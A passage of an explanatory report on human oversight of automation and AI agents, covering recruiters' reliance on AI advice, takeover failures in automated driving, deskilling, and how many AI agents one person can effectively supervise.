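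Recruiters without AI spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds more, a clear difference. Those with the 85% AI spent 1.4 seconds less than recruiters without AI, which is within the margin of error. The weaker AI seems to have made recruiters work harder than they would have alone, which fits these times better than the usual summary that good AI made them lazy. Dell'Acqua's other measure of effort, how often recruiters clicked to reveal parts of an application, did not differ significantly between the two AIs.

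The evidence on accuracy is weaker. People decided correctly 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The gap between the two AIs could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). Dell’Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that rewarded confidence in right answers and penalised confidence in wrong ones. On that scale the weaker AI raised scores by 0.29 points and the better one by 0.08, from a base of 7.08, and the difference was borderline significant (*p* = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). The claim that better AI led to worse decisions therefore depends mostly on how confident people were.

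Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the usual reading makes the wrong comparison. The better AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, and adding a recruiter lowered this to about 74%. On this view, the recruiters intervened too much, and an employer should remove them from simple prediction tasks instead of trying to keep them attentive.

The paper's estimates of how often recruiters followed the advice show where the loss arose. Each decision was a yes or a no, so a recruiter who went against the advice either corrected a wrong answer or reversed a right one. The corrections and reversals below are calculated from the other figures. All figures are per 100 applications, and some rows are off by one because of rounding.

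| AI's accuracy alone | Advice followed | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overturned | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 53 | 24 of 25 | 23 of 75 | 75 |
| 85 | 74 | 8 of 15 | 18 of 85 | 74 |
| 100 | 85 | None needed | 15 of 100 | 85 |

When the AI was right 85% of the time, recruiters corrected about half of its mistakes but reversed more than a fifth of its right answers. Right answers were far more common, so the recruiters' changes did more harm than good. If reversing a right answer is as harmful as missing a mistake, a checker who catches half of this AI's mistakes must reverse fewer than about 9% of its right answers to improve on the AI alone. Recruiters overruled even the perfect AI 15% of the time, after reading that it was right in more than 99% of cases.

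In the first row, recruiters with the weaker AI corrected nearly all its mistakes, which seems to support Dell'Acqua. But the estimates behind this figure may be somewhat off, since people who got 28% of applications wrong on their own are unlikely to have spotted 24 out of every 25 mistakes. Even if the figure is right, the corrections and reversals cancelled out.

Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate. The instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". Any of these words might have affected the recruiters, and Collins suspects that the percentages had no effect. The recruiters could hardly have learned the difference from practice either, because over eight applications, an AI that is right 75% of the time makes two mistakes on average, and one that is right 85%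 of the time makes 1.2. Collins is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

His objection is persuasive for this task, where the recruiters had little to add, but it does not show that people should leave every task. A payment clerk may have information the AI lacks, such as a supplier's recent change of bank, and a missed fraud can cost far more than a delayed payment. People can also put in less effort and still overrule the AI too much. In an online fact-checking experiment by Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky, people made less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight.

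### Who should have the final say

A person's effort also depends on whether their findings can change the outcome. Athey, Bryan and Gans, in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model an organisation that can give the final decision to an employee or to an AI. The AI's choices may match the organisation's interests more closely than the employee's, but the employee has less reason to spend effort learning which option is best if the AI will decide anyway.

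Suppose an AI picks the best supplier for 90% of a company's orders. A buyer who investigates could identify the best supplier for 96%, but would favour a familiar firm over the best one in 3% of orders. If the AI's choice is final, the buyer has no reason to do any research, and the company gets the best supplier for 90% of orders. If the buyer decides, the buyer does the research and the company gets the best supplier for 93%. The company should therefore let the buyer decide, despite the favouritism, unless it can get an AI that is right more than 93% of the time.

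In the model, an organisation that wants the employee's effort is more likely to let the employee decide. It may also spend less on making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased AI. Miller (2020), writing for Stanford's business school, describes the four arrangements that Athey and colleagues distinguish in this work.

| Name | Who has the final say | How human effort fits in |
|---|---|---|
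| Replacement AI | AI | The AI is good enough to need none, though training it may be very expensive |
| Unreliable AI | AI | The AI errs often enough that people stay alert and correct it |
| Augmentation AI | Person | Good advice helps without removing the reason to work |
| Antagonistic AI | Person | The AI's choices displease people, who work to change them |

Antagonistic AI, the strangest of these, gives people a reason to be attentive because they dislike what will happen if they do nothing. The payment office could do this by having its AI hold doubtful invoices by default. A clerk who neglected one would then hear from the unpaid supplier, but might never hear about a neglected invoice that the AI had paid by default.

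However, the extra effort may not help the organisation. In an example Miller reports, a hiring manager prefers candidates who resemble the manager, and the company introduces an unbiased AI. The manager then reads every application carefully to find arguments for hiring the same people as before. If the company lets the AI overrule the manager, it removes the bias but also the manager's motivation.

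The analysis is theoretical and doesn't measure the trade-off it identifies. It does suggest examining how much authority a checker has in practice. With checked AI, the clerk formally has the last word. But if approving takes one click while rejecting takes a form and a conversation with a manager, the clerk has much less reason to look for faults.

### Checking a coding agent's work

Programmers who check an AI agent's code can put in effort and still look in the wrong place, whereas in the effort models a worker who tries harder makes better decisions. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the October 2026 oversight study mentioned earlier, 36 people each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct, two had an error that made the automated tests fail and a comment explaining the problem, and two had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but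 passed the tests. The instructions warned participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. Very few accepted the code once the tests passed. The paper traces how far each attempt to check the code went.

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
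| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes. The largest drop was between making some check and examining a specific risk. Many people reran their existing example, or asked the agent to check its own work without telling it what to look for. In one task, the agent's code for totaling a customer's charges ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge might not. In five cases, participants produced evidence of a defect but failed to see what it meant, which is hard to explain by a lack of effort.

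People who resolved a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who did not. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference overstates the benefit of checking for longer.

Overconfidence was common. Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained. *Looks Fine to Me* also cites a 2026 paper by Samuel Kaufman and colleagues, which found that programmers were poor and overconfident judges of assertions (statements in code about what should be true) written by language models. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence ratings. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a point higher on the task where they caught the defect.

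After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. They then resolved 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. The share who made extra checks stayed at about 92%, so they seem to have checked better rather than more often. Seeing their results may have taught them what to look for, but they had also had more practice, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Four of the six solutions in the experiment were wrong, and the agent's reliability did not vary between participants, so the experiment does not show how people behave when an agent is usually right. Interviews with 12 regular users of AI, held before the experiment, are more relevant. One described examining a system's work at first, then said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Others said they checked less when they were short of time or the stakes were low, as the effort model predicts.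 A participant in the experiment gave low stakes as a reason for not trying harder, so people may check more carefully when their own work depends on it.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to AI agents were not measurably better at catching the agents' mistakes.

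## What happens when a person must take over from the machine

In a takeover, a person takes control back from a machine, usually after the machine has failed. The person often has no warning and has to start in the middle of work they may not have done by hand for months, whereas someone reviewing an invoice can start from the documents on the screen.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, yet leave those same operators every task the designers cannot work out how to automate. Those tasks include responding to failures, which are rare and hard to handle.

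Automation takes away the practice an operator needs to take over from the machine. Experienced operators can change a plant's output by hand with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, whereas a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, particularly timing, so an expert who has only watched screens for a long time may control the plant like a beginner. The operator then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from a clumsy correction. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and lectures are a poor substitute for practice because people build this knowledge by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

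Automation also takes away operators' awareness of the plant's current state. Someone running a process by hand knows what it has just done, what it will probably do next and what they intend to do about it. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators would sometimes come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond to an alarm at once has very little information to act on.

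Taking over requires more skill than ordinary operation because something is already wrong, but the person who must do it has become less skilled. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on training. She argued from plant experience and other people's experiments, and did not measure how large any of these losses of skill are.

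### Where the time goes

A person taking over has to notice that something is wrong, understand the situation, decide what to do and act. Automation can delay the first step by hiding the problem. If a tank is leaking, for example, a controller may keep the level steady by opening the inlet valve further, so the readings look normal until the valve is fully open. Bainbridge advised designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious.

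In March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
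|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The driving system detects the pedestrian but does not recognise her as one |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| 2.5 | Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning would have sounded, had it been on |
| 1.4 | Volvo's factory-fitted automatic braking would have begun, had it been on |
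| 1.2 | The driving system recognises an imminent collision and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

Nearly all of the delay came before the operator looked up. Understanding the situation, deciding what to do and beginning to steer then took only about a second in total. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the crash. Better training in emergency steering would have made little difference, because the operator was looking at a phone.

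The operator was streaming a television show and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, though watching television at the wheel also clearly broke Uber's rules. The agency also faulted Uber. Supervisors rarely watched the videos of operators, and about five months before the crash the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

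Uber had designed the one-second delay partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take control. Uber therefore expected the operator to take over when almost no time was left. It had also switched off Volvo's warning and braking systems, because their radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies so that both systems could run at the same time.

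A driver can look at the road without completing the second step, understanding. Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Fords in a hands-free mode that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes how one of the Fords, in San Antonio, hit a stationary Honda at about 75 miles an hour. The road gave a clear view of the Honda for about 12 seconds, and the driver of a car ahead had swerved around it. The Ford's camera-based monitor had warned its driver twice to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds he looked ahead for about one second in total, and his final glance lasted 0.2 seconds. Glances this short could reset the monitor's timer, but they gave him too little time to see that the Honda was not moving.

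The NTSB cites two experiments that help explain this. In one, people saw brief clips of road scenes and missed 57% of sudden hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. In the other, a driving simulation, people took two seconds on average to respond to a hazard after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions. These people were steering for themselves, so looking away slows even a driver who is already in control of the car.

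The second Ford crash, in Philadelphia, is weaker evidence about automation because the driver was going 72 miles an hour in a 45 zone and the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol was well above the legal limit. She faced forward for the last five seconds, apparently holding a phone in her line of sight, and the monitor could not distinguish this from watching the road.

### More automation, before and after a failure

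Crash investigations show how a takeover can fail but not how often. Linda Onnasch and colleagues looked for a general pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or also took over a later stage, for example by choosing an action as well as analysing information.

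For each experiment, a score from −1 to +1 shows how well the ranking of systems by degree of automation agreed with their ranking by people's results. A score of +1 means that the measured result always rose with more automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent direction.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
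| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation went with better routine work and worse work after a failure, as Bainbridge would have expected. The results for workload and awareness are less consistent. Workload fell with automation on average, but the fall was only borderline significant, and two experiments found a sharp rise. Awareness fell in five experiments, stayed the same in four and improved in two. The correlations also don't measure the effects in practical units such as time, so an office can't work out from a figure of −0.34 whether its clerks will need ten extra minutes or two extra days after a breakdown.

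Onnasch and colleagues then looked at six experiments that compared machines that only gathered or analysed information with machines that also helped choose the action. In these experiments, the correlation rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. They concluded that the losses mostly begin when the machine starts choosing, perhaps because people who make the choice themselves stay aware of the situation. In the payment office, software that flags a changed account number would therefore be safer than software that recommends "pay", because a recommendation helps choose the action.

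The −0.90 is much less certain than it looks, however. It appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, since the other four have no result for performance by hand after a failure. The same three researchers ran those two experiments, and two of them are also authors of the meta-analysis. The idea is still plausible and useful for design.

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, so the pattern may not carry over to real workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of experiments reasonable but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex systems, which they consider different in kind from simple ones. They prefer to develop design principles by observing complex work. An office could do something similar by switching its AI off for a morning and seeing how the clerks cope.

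### Whether partial driving automation prevents crashes

Driving offers far more data than any experiment. In partial driving automation, a system steers, controls speed and keeps its distance from other cars while the driver watches the road and stays ready to intervene. It is one form of partial automation, and it depends on the driver taking over quickly.

Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared crash rates for Nissan and BMW cars with and without partial driving automation. Nissans with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than those with no crash-avoidance features, but Nissans with only a collision warning and automatic emergency braking also had 49% fewer (IIHS, 2024).

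But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers would seldom have had the system on, so Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, doubts that the automation produced it. Better headlights may explain some of the gap, because the Nissans with automation were more likely to have them and the differences were greatest after dark. The BMW system had no significant effect on crashes in which a car left its lane.

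A much larger study supports the same conclusion. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a group of carmakers and US government agencies, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) estimates that automatic emergency braking cuts front-to-rear crashes by 49%. Lane keeping, which steers briefly when a car drifts, was associated with 5.3% fewer crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. For cars that also had lane centering, which steers continuously, the figure was 4.4%.

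With emergency braking, the person drives and the machine watches for danger. Partial driving automation reverses these roles. Fitts and colleagues recommended the first arrangement for air traffic control in 1951, and the crash data support it for cars.

These data do not show that partial driving automation makes driving more dangerous, though. Most drivers use it only occasionally, and neither study's data showed whether it was on at the time of a crash. Smooth automatic driving may prevent some crashes while failed takeovers cause others. Cicchino cites a study of Cadillac drivers in which hard braking was less likely with the system engaged.

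Evidence on drivers' attention is mixed too. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers of automated cars became less aware of the road when they did other tasks. But *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that studies disagree about whether partial automation makes drivers look away more or changes their mental workload. A driver who keeps watching the road may take over well, so a system's safety depends a good deal on what drivers do with the attention it frees.

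### Removing the driver

Google's self-driving car project tried supervised automation on its own employees and gave it up. Google's monthly report for October 2015 describes how volunteers used the cars on the freeway part of their commute, starting in 2012. They promised to watch the road at all times and knew that cameras were recording them. One still turned around to search the back seat for a phone charger while the car was traveling at 65 miles an hour.

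Google decided to develop cars that need no human driver, and the project later became Waymo. It gave two reasons for changing course. People quickly came to trust the car and then found it hard to switch in and out of driving, and a driver who took back control might not understand the surroundings well enough to choose the right action. Both are examples of the loss of awareness that Bainbridge described in another setting. Google did not publish how often its volunteers stopped watching, and its account also served to justify its business plan.

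Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. The industry calls this high driving automation, meaning that the cars need no driver within their operating areas but cannot drive everywhere. Waymo has to report small bumps that human drivers often don't, so Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that count, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. They ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them 40% less often.

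Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, *Fortune* reported in November 2026. The article also reported that California barred Waymo from freeways on November 11, after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but continued to operate on city streets. It said that nobody was hurt and no car had collided with anything.

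The studies of Waymo's cars compare them with ordinary people in ordinary cars. The human figures include drunk drivers and old cars without emergency braking, which on its own prevents about half of front-to-rear crashes. Waymo's figures therefore can't be combined with the Nissan and BMW results to show that removing the driver makes a car safer. Showing that would require testing the same car on the same roads with and without a supervising driver.

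The reduction in crashes also depends on where the cars drive. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports IIHS findings that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco. A result from one city's streets is therefore a poor predictor of results in another city or on freeways. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that a US insurance trade association wants data on the severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently.

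Waymo's record shows that a car can drive for a very long time without anyone ready to take the wheel and still crash less than people do. But the freeway closures show a drawback of having nobody there. An inattentive person in the driver's seat might have been no help in the last second before a collision, but could well have noticed over half a minute that the car was driving into a building site.

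### Lost skill

Loss of skill also affects slower takeovers, including those in offices. Vu and colleagues list it as a long-term effect of automation and describe how people lose their knowledge of a process they no longer take part in. They also cite research in which this loss made software robots for office tasks harder to maintain. If the last experienced clerk has left a payment office, there may be nobody who can process an unusual invoice by hand, even with plenty of time.

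The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Once the system was in place, they used it for some examinations and not for others.

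The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The 95% confidence interval for this fall of six percentage points is roughly 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Lost skill is only one of the remaining explanations. The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Doctors may have been busier and more tired. Osmani also thought three months was a short time for such experienced specialists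 to lose a skill.

Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations with AI, which was also below the earlier rate without AI. Trials usually find that AI increases detection, so something else in the clinics or their patients may have changed.

Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but lost the habit of searching the screen actively, because they had grown used to a marker appearing beside each growth. The result would be the same for a patient whose doctor has to work without AI that day, but the remedy would differ, because a habit might return after a few days of unaided work while a lost skill needs retraining.

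### When a takeover is a reasonable plan

A takeover can work only if the person has time to notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and act before it causes harm. The payment office can estimate how much time these steps need and how much is available. Suppose its AI starts approving wrong amounts at 2:00 p.m. and the bank sends the day's payments at 5:00. If an alarm sounds within five minutes, and a clerk needs 90 minutes to work out which payments are wrong and 45 minutes to correct them, the office finishes with 40 minutes to spare. If there is no alarm and the clerk first looks at the system at 4:00, the same work ends at 6:15, after the bank has sent the payments.

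Bainbridge gave similar advice for industrial plants. If stopping the process is simple and cheap, the machine should stop it automatically. People can handle the shutdown if it can safely wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the damage would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For the office, the equivalent of this cheap automatic stop is to have the bank hold all payments whenever the AI's results look abnormal.

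The evidence suggests that designers should avoid arrangements in which an idle person must take over quickly. They can also automate the emergency response, as Volvo's braking did, or give the work back to the person and use the machine as a safeguard. The evidence is strongest for takeovers that must happen within seconds, where crash investigations and experiments give consistent results, although no study has compared all the alternatives on the same task.

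A person who was doing something else can still take over from the machine if there is enough time. Most office failures leave a clerk minutes or hours to respond, but that time ends when the harm becomes irreversible, which may be sooner than it seems. For example, money sent to a fraudster may be gone within the hour, though a wrong entry in the accounts can wait until Monday.

The rule is also too strict for people who stay involved. Plant operators who respond to alarms throughout the day keep learning how the process behaves, and Bainbridge suggested that other operators could run it by hand briefly each shift. She knew of one plant where the operators switched to manual control at night unless a manager was present. Cars could share the work with drivers in a similar way. Some systems keep steering when the driver makes a small correction, while others switch off. IIHS's *Partial automation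 that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* favours the first design based on a survey of 1,260 owners, though owners' reports are weaker evidence than crash rates.

Taking over is hardest in an aircraft, because it cannot stop in mid-air until help arrives. Pilots can gain time by using responses that practice has made automatic, which takes frequent sessions in a realistic simulator. But simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of set responses to particular failures.

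## How many AI agents one person can supervise

A clerk who supervises several AI agents has to instruct each one, answer its questions and check its results. While the clerk helps one agent, any other that gets stuck has to wait. Robotics researchers met this problem when they tried to let one person control several robots. They use the term fan-out for the number of robots a person can run effectively at once.

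### The simple estimate

The basic formula comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. They assume that a robot's progress declines once its user stops paying attention to it. A simple robot, for instance, may travel in the direction its user has set until it reaches a tree, and then stop. Neglect time is how long a robot can run alone before its progress falls below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is what the user must then put in to get it going again, and most of that is thinking, not handling the controls. With both in minutes,

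fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Suppose the payment office has agents that investigate disputed invoices. Each works alone for 30 minutes and then needs the clerk for five, so fan-out is 35/5, or 7. The clerk starts one agent, spends five minutes on each of the other six, and gets back to the first just as it stops.

A higher fan-out isn't always better. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can go longer without attention if it drives more slowly. Fan-out can also fall without reducing output. If a better model did the same investigation in three minutes, fan-out would drop from 7 to 1.6, but the clerk would still handle 12 disputes an hour, because each takes five minutes of the clerk's time. Fan-out measures how many agents it takes to keep a person busy, while the amount of work they finish depends on how much each agent gets done per minute of that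 person's attention.

### Why the real number is lower

The estimate of seven assumes that the clerk can switch between disputes without a pause. If the clerk needs three minutes to recall each dispute, each interaction takes eight minutes and fan-out falls to 38/8, or 4.75. Olsen and Goodrich expected interaction effort to grow with the number of robots, since the user has to remember the state of each, so the three minutes could well become five.

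The estimate also assumes that two agents never need help at the same time. The table allows for such overlaps. Agents run for an average of 30 minutes before they stop, and each then needs the clerk for an average of eight minutes. Both times follow exponential distributions, and the clerk helps agents in the order they stop.

| Agents open | Agents working at a given moment | Average wait for the clerk | Share of time the clerk is busy |
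|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 4 minutes | 57% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 11 minutes | 82% |
| 7 | 3.6 | 21 minutes | 95% |
| 10 | 3.7 | 42 minutes | Over 99% |

Fewer than four of the seven agents are working here, compared with the simple estimate of six working while the clerk helps the seventh. Adding three more agents mostly lengthens the queue, because a clerk who spends eight minutes on every 30-minute run can keep at most 3.75 agents working.

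Even this estimate is generous, because it assumes that the clerk always knows which agents have stopped. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's* (Corbin, Kunzi and Yue, 2009), a set of course slides on drone control, lists three reasons why a drone may wait. The operator may be working on its problem, may be busy with another drone, or may have lost track of the situation and not yet responded to a change. The slides present a study, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), which added these waits to the fan-out formula and tested it with simulated drones. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67%, and most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Capacity still fell by 36% in a highly automated system that acted unless the operator objected, which should have removed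 most of the queuing. A 67% reduction would cut an estimate of seven agents to about 2.3, and a 36% reduction would cut it to about 4.5.

People also misjudge how long a machine can run unattended. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) distinguishes how long a robot can actually run from how long its user believes it can, and reports that the two most common models of fan-out, the number of robots one person can control, both predict too many. The further the user's estimate is from the truth, the lower the fan-out. A clerk who believes a 30-minute agent can run for only ten minutes will interrupt it three times as often as necessary and, if each interruption takes eight minutes, could run only about two agents. If the clerk believes it can run for an hour, it may be stuck for 30 minutes before anyone checks it.

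Real agents often stop much sooner than the one in the example. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in the months up to early 2026, half of the stretches of work by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted less than about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes. For a user who takes 45 seconds to read and reply, a 45-second run gives a fan-out of two. Agents have improved since then, so typical runs may now be longer.

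Some of those stops look avoidable. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% of cases and to ask for missing passwords or access in 12%, according to a classification by Claude itself. The user could have supplied much of that information at the start. But the most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches, and the user may not know which to choose until the agent has done some work.

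### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

The fullest account of people supervising many agents at work comes from Anthropic, which sells such agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

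That does not mean each employee keeps six agents busy all day. The count includes subagents, which are helpers an agent starts for parts of a job, and it assumes every employee works exactly 40 hours a week. It excludes waits of more than 30 minutes, so it may include shorter ones. However, it leaves out agents that run without an employee directing them, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report.

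In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports for *Fortune* that agents used by Anthropic's employees spent about 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. The clerk in the worked example would have to open about 19 agents to reach that figure, though Anthropic's employees also leave sessions waiting when they go to meetings or lunch.

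The 80% isn't necessarily waste, because keeping agents busy may matter very little to the business. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study never discusses whether it does. A paused agent needs no salary and uses hardly any computing power, so it makes sense for agents to wait for people rather than the reverse. In the table above, the clerk is busy 95% of the time with seven agents, each idle about half the time. Waiting is a problem when someone needs the result soon or when the facts change in the meantime.

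The figures on reading are more worrying. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need just to read one week of output from their own agents at 250 words a minute. The last column adds how much of that output someone could read in ten hours.

| Department | Hours to read one week of output | Share readable in ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 83% |
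| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 38% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 23% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 2% |

At that reading speed, 424 hours is more than six million words. Nobody needs to read all of it, because agents write a lot of intermediate text on the way to a result. But reading is the easy part of checking. A finance clerk who has read a figure still has to find out whether it is right. An engineer who reads a random 2% of the output will see about 2% of the faults. To catch more, the engineer needs tests or other signs of where to look.

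Employees have responded by doing more of what the study calls meta-work, such as writing reusable instructions for agents, building dashboards to monitor them and planning or reviewing their work. One example was an agent that sorts requests from other agents. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of chats, and Hochstein gives 29% for infrastructure staff, the highest of any group. These figures come from an automatic classifier that sorted a sample of 2,000 one-line chat summaries, counting a short chat as much as a long one. The rise suggests that supervision has grown, but it can't show how many hours supervision takes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a story from *The Guardian*, wrongly describes the 22% as a share of employees' time.

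Output also grew, to 5.1 times as many code changes per engineer as in December 2025. The study also compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and the adopters went on to add much more code. However, they chose when to adopt, and may have done so just as they began a big project.

These findings may not generalise to other organisations. Anthropic tripled in size within a year, its staff know the product unusually well, and one employee described constant pressure to use Claude for everything. The company has not released the raw data. Bot Mutiny reports that outside researchers questioned the company's motives because it expected to list on the stock market soon. A payment office that adopts the same agents may see much smaller gains in output, though its clerks would face the same limit on how much they can read.

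### Fatigue, switching and mistakes

The time people spend supervising agents is easier to measure than the strain it causes. One employee who spoke of "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention" was clearly feeling that strain, but we can't tell from one remark how common it is or whether it leads to errors. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown, so work with agents has not replaced meetings.

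Part of the strain may come from interruptions that all look equally urgent. An engineer quoted by Hochstein complained that agents ask for help with a juice box as insistently as with a bleeding finger. The fan-out formula assumes that the person always turns to the right agent next. If every request looks the same, the clerk has to open each one to find out which matters, and loses time switching between them.

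The drone simulations suggest that people lose track of machines before they run out of time to help them. The vigilance experiment with three displays suggests the same, though none of these studies involved office workers supervising AI agents.

Anthropic's evidence on mistakes is more reassuring. Its study found that people deleted or reversed agent-written code and code the same person wrote by hand at similar rates, comparing work from the same month and the same part of the codebase. But the comparison would not show a decline in both kinds of code, which could have happened if engineers had become too busy to check anything properly. Faults that nobody noticed would also not have led to reversals.

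More agents can mean many more missed faults even if each agent is as reliable as before. Suppose a clerk has four hours a day for checking, which allows five minutes for each of 48 results. With twice as many agents, the clerk has two and a half minutes for each of 96. If 5% of results are faulty and the detection rate falls from 80% to 50%, missed faults increase fivefold, from about one every two days to more than two a day, while output only doubles. Judged by fan-out alone, the change would look like a success. These detection rates are invented, and an office would have to measure its own.

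### When checking costs more than doing

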